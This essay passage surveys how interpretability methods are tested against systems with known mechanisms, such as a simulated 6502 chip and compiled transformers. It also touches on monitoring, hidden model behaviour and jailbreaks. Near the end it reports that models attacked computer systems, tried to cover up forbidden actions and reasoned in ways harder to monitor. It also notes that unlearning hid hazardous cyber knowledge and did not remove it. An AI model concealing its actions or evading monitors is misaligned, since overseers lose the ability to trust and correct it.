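Researchers usually cannot check the results of these methods on a cell or a language model, because nobody knows the true mechanism. They can check them on simulated gene networks, like the one in DREAM5, on machines that people designed, and on neural networks with a built-in mechanism.

### The biologist and the radio

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on it, yet it seemed to get more confusing as the facts accumulated. A mathematics teacher had once recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Lazebnik therefore imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio that had about a hundred components.

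Biologists studying a radio would buy many identical working ones, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory would find that the radio needs a long metal rod. Another would find that it plays without the rod but needs a graphite object. They would argue over which part mattered more until someone noticed a switch that determines which one the radio uses. Each laboratory would be right for one position of the switch, just as a yeast knockout result is right for one growth medium.

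A complete catalogue of the parts, their connections and the effects of removing each part would help the biologists replace a burnt-out part. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts are out of tune, and the biologists couldn't see this from the parts' appearance or connections. Lazebnik argues that an engineer could fix such a radio because engineers have a formal language for describing how parts combine. Circuit diagrams use standard symbols, so every engineer reads them the same way and can recognize a familiar module, such as an amplifier, in an unfamiliar device. They also include the quantities needed to calculate what the device should do. A biologist's diagram of proteins and arrows rarely allows such a calculation.

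The story is a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence that biologists would fail. It also applies only partly to neural networks, whose weights and equations form an exact diagram from which anyone can calculate the output. Interpretability researchers lack a higher-level description, like the one that lets an engineer see an amplifier instead of a collection of resistors and transistors.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

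Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that the ones with faulty video have damaged video cards. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran an experiment of this kind on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Another team had reconstructed the wiring of the chip's 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs, which made it possible to simulate the voltage on every wire.

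The chip's "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. To damage a transistor, Jonas and Kording forced its input high, which left it permanently switched on. They then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

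Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to treat the 186 transistors in the second row as specialised for Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, because transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Suppose that Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction while starting up and the other two games do not. Of the three games, a fault in the circuit for that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop any other program that needs the instruction. The experiment shows that Donkey Kong depends on a transistor in that circuit, but not that the transistor's function is specific to that game.

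Several other methods from neuroscience gave similarly limited results. The activity of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five examples that Jonas and Kording present have no direct connection with brightness. They also tested for Granger causality, which means that one signal's past helps to predict another's future. This test correctly showed that the chip's registers, which store numbers, affect its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

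Some of these findings were true, but they did not reveal the basic cycle in which the chip fetches, decodes and carries out each instruction. The simulation could record everything, so the failure was not due to a lack of data. The simulation itself predicts the effect of every lesion without explaining any of them. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) excludes such cases by requiring a description to be economical as well as faithful.

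### Better tasks, interventions and levels of description

Jonas and Kording suggested that the lesions would have been much more informative about which parts of the chip perform an arithmetic operation if the chip had repeated that one operation at every step. They also suggested that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) object that the experiment involved no real behaviour. The simulation covered ten seconds of each game with nobody playing, and the study tested no hypothesis about what the chip had to do. They think an engineer would start with the movements on the screen, the scoring and the responses to the joystick, and then ask how the chip produces them. Research on barn owls followed this order. Owls can locate a sound by the difference in when it reaches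 each ear. In 1948 Jeffress proposed that a brain could measure this difference with delay lines and cells that detect simultaneous signals, and experiments on owls later confirmed most of the predictions. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so researchers can learn what to look for by analysing a task, but not which mechanism they will find.

This advice also suits the indirect object task, where a simple rule for choosing the name helps make sense of the heads. It suits the microprocessor less well, because an analysis of Space Invaders would mostly describe the program in memory, and the same chip can run completely different programs.

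Other critics focused on the interventions. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, barely affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself lowered the score more than cutting any other single connection. The neuron evidently harmed performance when it lacked this connection, and removing it entirely avoided that harm.

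They then removed neurons in many combinations and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, which is the average drop in score when that neuron is removed, taken over random orders of removing all the neurons. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to score 1 point. The point is lost only when the second of them is removed, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, although removing either one alone has no effect. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network. Nobody had designed the network, so there was no known correct ranking to check this against. The damage from cutting neuron 0's self-connection is better evidence that removing neurons one at a time had missed something.

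NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes starting with the smallest components and working up. An experimenter could set the inputs of one transistor and record its output, then do the same for small groups of transistors to identify logic gates, and then for larger circuits such as adders. This would probably work on a chip, where modules have well-defined inputs and outputs, but the essay acknowledges that nobody is sure what the modules are in a brain.

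The chip may also be a poor stand-in for a trained network. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, points out that engineers keep the levels of a computer separate so that game designers can ignore transistors. Training instead gradually adjusts all of a network's weights to improve overall performance, which may tie its components more closely to the tasks it performs. The essay offers this as a guess about why researchers have found so many interpretable units in neural networks. If the guess is right, lesions might be more informative in a language model than in the 6502, but testing that requires networks whose mechanism researchers already know.

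### Neural networks with a built-in mechanism

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. For the sequence x, a, c, x, it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head in the next layer averages these marks. Researchers can then check whether a method for finding circuits selects this MLP layer and this head.

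Compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so a method can succeed without handling superposition. Gupta and colleagues (2024) built InterpBench, a more realistic collection of transformers trained to follow known circuits. They patched a component's activation, made the same substitution in the intended algorithm, and trained the transformer to match the algorithm's resulting output. They also trained it to ignore changes to activations outside the circuit. This makes backup components outside the circuit less likely, so these transformers may be easier to analyze than real models, where compensation is common.

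If researchers know the true circuit, they can score a method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the circuit above a randomly chosen connection from outside it. Suppose a method gives the two true connections scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The true connection ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the method scores about 0.83, compared with an average of 0.5 for guessing.

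The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, uses this kind of score for an InterpBench transformer. It also measures the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes in four ordinary language models. One version of this measure gives higher scores to circuits that do the task well, and another to circuits that behave like the full model. In GPT-2 Small, for example, leaving out the negative name movers could improve a circuit's performance while making it behave less like the full model. The most successful methods were attribution methods, such as edge attribution patching, and methods that use training to learn which parts to keep.

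The benchmark also tests methods for locating causal variables, which are the intermediate quantities in a proposed algorithm. When a model adds two-digit numbers, for example, one such variable is whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. The sum 23 + 45 needs no carry, but 27 + 45 does. If an experimenter finds the activations that represent the carry and copies them from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 78 instead of 68. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

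Distributed alignment search, which learns the directions in activation space that make these swaps work, did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison favours distributed alignment search because it trains on the same kind of swap used for scoring, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without any information about the variable. The result is still evidence against the hope that these features would correspond to the variables of an algorithm.

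### When several explanations fit

A successful swap does not rule out other explanations that would pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated identifiability, meaning whether the usual tests could single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including:

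- (X OR Y) AND NOT (X AND Y)
- (X AND NOT Y) OR (Y AND NOT X)

Méloux and colleagues first removed everything outside each candidate circuit and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, they could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with the activations. They then started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each. Using swaps like the one in the addition example, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

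These counts exaggerate the variety, since circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. But this doesn't explain why two different algorithms both passed perfectly. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five also raised the median number of explanations, from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the benefit levelled off after four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

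Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in language models. The study started from an experiment by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used smaller models and similar questions that required two steps, such as identifying Simba and then his uncle. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

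Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference.

This need not mean that the model contains two separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the preference by 1 logit. If the preference for the right answer is 4 logits, any five neurons can reverse it, so two separate groups can each do so. If it is 7 logits, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The results fit this explanation fairly well. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and separate groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a preference below 4 logits but only 4 of the 13 with a stronger one. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the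 results.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different reasonable choices of analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. It also cites an experiment in which changing the input statistics led to circuits with different structures that performed the same computation. Researchers therefore have to compare what the circuits do as well as which components they contain.

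### Proposed remedies

One response is that explanations need not be unique if they are useful. Two accounts of a network may both predict its behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable provided that researchers say what the explanation is for. They also mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Rival circuits are often easier to tell apart than these formulations. If only one circuit includes a particular neuron, an experimenter can remove that neuron from the full network and see whether the behaviour changes, although redundancy may hide the effect.

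In the XOR experiments, looking for the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, because several were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in the full requirements of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. These require the algorithm to account for all the network's states and researchers to justify leaving out any component.

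This standard has its own problems. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction becomes meaningless without limits on how the network may encode the algorithm's variables, because almost any algorithm could fit if the encoding can be arbitrarily complicated. Most researchers avoid this by assuming a linear encoding, but some networks may not use one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that requiring strict equivalence makes it hard to judge partial explanations, which include most explanations of language models.

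Lin and Liu recommend stating the assumptions that would make a causal conclusion valid. A causal conclusion from activation patching assumes that the chosen components include all the causal routes, that patching does not activate a dormant route, and that the readout measures the property of interest. Stating these assumptions would not make an explanation unique, but it would show other researchers what to test. Backup heads, for example, are direct evidence against the assumption that a circuit includes all the routes.

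### Showing what a part does

The microprocessor lesions established what Hu and colleagues call causal relevance, but not causal role. Yavuz found a similar case in a language model that had to choose a country's capital from two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The selected neurons also affected the model's preference on reworded and new questions.

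But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant, typically varying by about 0.12 around values of about 2.5. The model thus depended on a signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal contained information about the particular country or city. The signal resembles the constant contribution of the weight row in GENERator. Replacing activations with those from similar inputs can reveal this, unlike a comparison with random neurons.

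To test a proposed role, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to predict where and when a perturbation should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should not. Suppose a researcher thinks a wire in a chip carries a 1 into the eights column during binary addition. If they force the wire to stay at 1, the chip should add an extra 8 and calculate 4 + 3 as 15. It should still calculate 4 + 4 correctly, because that sum needs the carry anyway. The same pattern should appear in every program that uses this adder. These predictions are much more specific than predicting that Donkey Kong will crash.

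The swap that should change 68 to 78 is a similar test for a language model. Many accounts of the component would predict that ablating it makes the answer wrong, but few of them would predict that the swap changes the answer to 78. Researchers can also test a component's proposed role by measuring intermediate steps. If S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention, altering the S-inhibition heads' output should change which name the name movers attend to, but the name movers should still be able to copy that name. If the S-inhibition heads instead wrote the answer directly, altering their output could change the answer without changing which name the name movers attend to.

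The *Lion King* experiment provides partial evidence that the 12 neurons play a role. Across the two-step questions, replacing their activations typically raised the intermediate answer's logit by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, so the replacement did more than suppress the right answer. But substituting activations from an unrelated two-step question also greatly reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz does not conclude that the neurons represent only the intermediate answer.

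Researchers also need to find out how the roles depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neurons in both halves of a brain region were active during the delay. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, the normal pattern of activity soon returned, but when they silenced both, it had not returned by the end of the delay. This suggests that either half can maintain the movement plan and help restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown that the recovery depended on the other half.

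## Where the comparison between cells and models fails

Many precautions in biological screens guard against noise that neural networks barely have. But interpretability researchers constantly have to ask whether their components are the right things to delete, which geneticists rarely have to ask about genes.

### Access to the system

Sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so a biologist cannot sequence the same cell both with and without a knockdown. An interpretability researcher can use each prompt as its own control by running the model on it with and without an ablation.

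Running each prompt both with and without an ablation can greatly reduce the number of prompts a researcher needs. Suppose a model's loss has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, and an ablation raises the loss by an average of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the size of the rise. If researchers run each prompt both ways, they need 100 prompts to estimate the average rise with a standard error of 0.02. They would need about 20,000 prompts in each set if they compared two separate sets, as biologists do with cells.

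Pairing is most useful for small interventions, because dividing the change in the readout by the small size of the intervention magnifies any error. Erramilli notes that using the same prompts for both runs can cancel their shared variation before that division.

An experimenter can set a model's activations exactly, whereas a CRISPR guide in a cell can fail or hit the wrong gene. No hidden common cause can influence an activation set this way. This control helps with single ablations, paired ablations and response matrices, but it helps most with network inference, because path patching measures direct connections that a biologist would have to calculate from noisy total effects.

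Good access to a model's internals doesn't prevent a researcher from picking a few lucky results out of thousands of components, or from testing too narrow a set of prompts. Only people who have the weights get this access. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some findings from open models to carry over to companies' private ones, but notes that outsiders cannot check whether they do.

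### What counts as a part

A gene occupies a particular stretch of DNA, so two laboratories that delete it remove the same thing. Attention heads are similarly well defined, because engineers chose them. Erramilli warns that researchers could lose this advantage if AI models help design their successors and the architectures become less familiar.

The choice is harder inside a layer. Activations are lists of numbers, which a researcher can describe using any of infinitely many sets of directions. In the residual stream, no set is special in principle, because the model would compute the same thing if someone rotated all the directions and adjusted the matrices that read from and write to the stream to match.

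The neurons inside an MLP layer are different, because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Suppose two neurons receive 3 and −3, and each passes on only positive values, so the outputs are 3 and 0. A researcher could also describe the inputs by their sum, 0, and their difference, 6. The same rule leaves both of these numbers unchanged, and converting them back gives outputs of 3 and −3 instead of 3 and 0. Directions that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues think this is why circuits built from these neurons were so much smaller than circuits built from the layer's outputs.

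A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* compares neurons that have several meanings to pleiotropic genes, but the resemblance may be superficial. Many pleiotropic genes make a protein with a single activity that several processes depend on, so a geneticist can look for that activity. Under superposition, the meanings that share a neuron need not be related.

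Two neurons can store three features, for example, if the features point in these directions:

- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can score each feature by multiplying the two activations by the feature's two numbers and adding the results. When only one feature is present, it scores 1 and the other two score −0.5. A later neuron can discard the negative scores. When two features are present together, each scores only 0.5, so the scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

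Ablating the second neuron leaves feature 1 intact but turns both of the other features into (−0.5, 0), which makes them indistinguishable to later layers. Ablating the direction of feature 1 instead also affects the other two, lowering their scores from 1 to 0.75. Under superposition, even a perfectly executed ablation has off-target effects. Pooled screens also work less well, because a mechanism that involves few features may involve many neurons.

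Erramilli tested intervening on a mixed direction. A small transformer learned to track two unrelated hidden processes, and a controller pushed on its activations to steer its estimate of the first. Using the correct direction reduced the mean squared error from 25.02 without control to 3.56. A controller that mixed in the second process did nearly as well (4.81), but the unwanted movement in the model's estimate of the second process rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Someone who measured only the first estimate would have thought the mixed direction was a good unit.

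### One computation in two bases

Erramilli's compiled transformer detects an A immediately before a B, and whether this requires an interaction between features depends on the basis. The full basis includes a direction for the finished detector, so no interaction is needed. The restricted basis contains only features available before the detector forms, such as "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B". In this basis, the separate effects of the features explain only about half the variance, and predicting the rest requires the product of the features.

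Simple arithmetic accounts for the half. If the letters A, B and C are equally likely, the best additive predictions are:

| Conditions that hold | Detector | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 5/9 |
| One | 0 | 2/9 |
| Neither | 0 | −1/9 |

A control program that reported only on the current letter was additive in both bases.

Erramilli then tested whether the transformer's output depends on the detector by overwriting the detector in the final residual stream with a reconstruction from the restricted basis. The additive reconstruction preserved about 55 per cent of the variance in the output, and the reconstruction with products preserved all of it. In one version of the program, the additive reconstruction had looked much better, explaining 93 per cent of the variance in the detector's own directions. It was accurate in the common case, where there is no AB, but poor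 at the rare positions that matter to the output.

Epistasis between two components therefore depends on how the components are defined. Two geneticists who delete the same pair of genes and measure growth on the same scale should find the same interaction, but two interpretability researchers who train different dictionaries on the same model may find different interactions and both be correct, because each dictionary defines its own components.

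### Neurons or learned features

For several years, most researchers who wanted units smaller than an attention head used learned features instead of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three reasons: single neurons respond to unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from layer to layer, and many neurons seem to contribute to each fact. Anthropic (2025) describes the feature-based method as finding interpretable features, then working out the circuits through which they interact.

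Early measurements of neuron interpretability were discouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a 2023 study of a small language model in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Another project that year found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made famous a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, but now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation. *Zoom In* also described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. The last layer of the same vision model had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable, but after the architecture was changed and the size and training data were kept the same, 99 to 100 per cent of its neurons were easy to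 interpret.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains new meanings that branch off from earlier ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These meanings look unrelated unless one has watched the neuron develop.

A neuron has two poles, its positive activations and its negative activations. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related ones. The estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor considers. The share of neurons that can be ablated without removing more than one job may be lower, because a neuron's two poles may do different jobs and setting the neuron to zero removes both. An experimenter could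 avoid this by ablating the neuron only on inputs where its activation has the relevant sign.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 per cent of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

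Arora and colleagues point out several problems with learned features: a dictionary only approximates the model, one feature may split into several or absorb part of another, and following a model through training requires extra computation for the dictionary. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually made it predict as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit of features requires several autoencoders at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

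Even if most neurons are interpretable, a complete explanation may need too many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that selects a few groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same percentage. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

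The number of experiments in a pooled screen grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts that matter, so screening everything behind one prediction would also take about 20 times as many experiments in the largest model. Narrow behaviours seem easier to screen, since the circuits for verb agreement contain only 200 neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons now seem the better default for knockouts and screens, because every researcher starts with the same list of neurons and using them introduces no reconstruction error. A learned direction is still worth using when no small set of neurons captures the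 variable.

### Feedback and time

The parts of a cell act on each other continuously, often in loops. In the *E. coli* network discussed in *Book Review*, there are 40 cases of a transcription factor regulating its own gene, compared with 1.2 ± 1.1 expected in a random network. Feedback can also completely hide a cause. Suppose a signal s raises an activity y, and a slower variable x lowers it:

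y = s − x

dx/dt = y − 1.

The variable x keeps changing until y equals 1. If s jumps from 3 to 5, y jumps from 1 to 3, then returns to 1 as x rises from 2 to 4. A biologist who measured y only before the jump and long after it would conclude that s has no effect on y. Cells use this kind of feedback to respond to changes in a signal but not to its constant background level.

An ordinary transformer computes its layers in a fixed order, so later layers cannot feed back into earlier ones during a run on fixed text. This particularly helps network inference, because the researcher knows that no arrow points to an earlier layer and doesn't have to wait for the system to settle.

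Generating text creates a feedback loop, because each token the model produces becomes part of its next input. Suppose an ablation changes the next token 1 per cent of the time. After 100 tokens, about 63 per cent of the model's texts will contain at least one change, and the model will predict every later token from different text. A logit difference at one position may therefore poorly predict what an ablation does to a long answer. To separate the ablation's direct effect from the effect of the changed text, a researcher can give the ablated model the text that the intact model wrote and measure its predictions at each position.

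A mutant animal may also reorganise itself over hours or years, whereas an ablated network can compensate only through calculations its weights already encode. This makes the immediate effects of an ablation easier to interpret, but the advantage disappears if training continues. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* examines models trained further to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A researcher who checked only whether the model still gave the right answers would have mistaken this for deletion.

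### Prompts and cell types

Biologists can order the same cell line another laboratory used and expect broadly similar cells, but a language model enters a new state with every prompt, and researchers have not agreed on a list of prompt types. Erramilli warns that an average over varied prompts can blend several mechanisms and describe none of them accurately. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference in English and nothing in French, its average effect over equal numbers of English and French prompts is 1, which is wrong for both languages.

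Researchers can easily test many prompts, but even a large test can miss rare exceptions. If a component behaves as predicted on 3,000 prompts drawn at random, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such prompts are exceptions. The test doesn't show how the component behaves on prompts of a different kind. In the essay, testingthewaters recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and raises this concern about the new results on neurons.

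All the methods depend on the choice of prompts, but screens depend on it most because they reduce thousands of components to a ranking. A component that matters only on rare prompts will rank near the bottom, much like a yeast gene that matters only in the presence of one drug would in a screen without that drug.

### States that never occur naturally

A cell without a gene may be sick, but mutations produce such cells in nature. In a neural network, researchers can set activations to any exact value, so they can create combinations that no input would ever produce.

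Erramilli's compiled transformers are a clear example. One version stores the detector's result as a number. Zeroing the detector's directions cut the output's R² from 1.00 to −0.05, about as bad as always predicting the average. The other version has one direction for "true" and one for "false", and exactly one of them is normally on. Zeroing both gave an R² of −0.51, much worse than predicting the average, because the final step received a state that never occurs in normal use. The extra damage therefore doesn't mean the detector matters more in this version. Swapping "true" and "false" would have tested the detector without creating such a state.

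This problem is likely to be worse in paired ablations and pooled screens, which alter more of the network at once.

### Evolution and training

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because people set the conditions but do not design the details. The comparison with evolution is looser, because mutations arise at random and spread if they help organisms reproduce, whereas a training algorithm calculates how changing each weight would affect the error and then adjusts all the weights together.

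Evolution sometimes copies a gene or a whole genome, and the copies keep similar DNA sequences for a long time, so geneticists can look for a gene's likely backup by comparing sequences. Ordinary training doesn't copy components, so a backup attention head need not have weights that resemble those of the head it replaces. Researchers have to find backups by experiment, which makes paired ablations even more important in networks than in cells.

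*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* also likens features to species competing for a niche. Suppose two circuits contribute a and b to a prediction whose correct value is 1. If a is 0.9 and b is 0, the remaining error is 0.1, so b gets only a tenth of the correction it would get if a were 0. A better circuit can thus leave a similar one with little training. This competition should leave little redundancy, but language models have a lot of redundancy, so competition cannot be the whole explanation.

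In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to treat circuits as units of selection and came to think that the hard part was defining a circuit. Organisms inherit genes as more or less definite units, but training has no obvious equivalent. Anyone arguing that selection shaped a particular circuit therefore has to establish first where that circuit begins and ends.

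Researchers can repeat a model's training from different random weights, change the data or the network's size, and save copies along the way. Cammarata trained versions of a vision model across a 300-fold range of sizes and followed individual neurons as they developed. Biologists can watch microbes evolve for thousands of generations, but they cannot rerun the history that produced yeast.

### The dispute over explaining networks part by part

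People have used biology to argue both for and against trying to explain a network from its parts. Wentworth's optimism in *Book Review* rests partly on robustness. The number of receptors on a cell varies by chance, for example, so a cell with 20 per cent more receptors might misjudge the strength of a signal. Some receptors avoid this by both activating and deactivating the same molecule. If R receptors activate it at a rate aR and deactivate it at a rate dR, the ratio of active to inactive molecules settles at

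aR / dR = a / d,

which doesn't depend on R. Wentworth's point is that few designs can do such a job reliably, so biologists who know those designs can recognise them. But activations in a network do not fluctuate like molecules in a cell, so training has less need of such designs. Cells are good evidence that people can understand some systems nobody designed, though part of the reason may not apply to networks.

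*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that ecosystems, brains and advanced AI systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn in detail what they will do is to let them run. An astronomer, by contrast, can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. On this view, better access to a network's internals would help only moderately. The essay argues for coarse models instead, such as the evolutionary argument that most sexual species should produce equal numbers of males and females, which makes a precise prediction but covers only one trait.

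The essay's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a 1.6-billion-dollar attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up. Irreducibility could explain its failure, but missing knowledge about the brain could explain it equally well, and critics at the time called the simulation premature. Researchers studying a neural network, by contrast, already have every weight. A commenter on the essay objected that detailed knowledge can yield coarse predictions. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who understood how it searches could predict that it would win. This objection seems right, and it fits the modest successes of the methods discussed here, which have predicted the average effects of new ablations on narrow tasks but not everything a model will write.

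Some physicists instead hope to find laws of neural networks like those that describe a gas by its pressure and temperature, without an account of each molecule. *Interpretability through two lenses* takes this view, and criticizes learned dictionaries for adding millions of features to a system that was already too complicated. As early evidence for general laws, it cites findings that different networks develop similar representations. It also acknowledges that this approach may not produce results that engineers can use directly.

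A commenter objected that if one rhyming sentence can get a model to break its rules, a law that averages over millions of parameters will miss the cause. This is a strong argument against relying on such laws for safety, but it doesn't rule out studying models in coarse units. An experimenter can perturb a whole layer or a community of attention heads as easily as a neuron, then test whether the simpler account predicts the effects of new interventions.

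The companies that invested most heavily in explaining models part by part have become less ambitious. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic was then selling. Twenty months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms and would concentrate on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

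A complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The other reasons are about urgency. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

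Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier, shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

These decisions are evidence that complete explanations are too slow for the companies' present needs, but not that such explanations are impossible. Causal experiments also remain necessary. Lindsey notes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on which features of the situation drove a model's decision. A text translation of the model's activity can suggest an answer, but testing that answer requires changing the suspected feature and running the model again.
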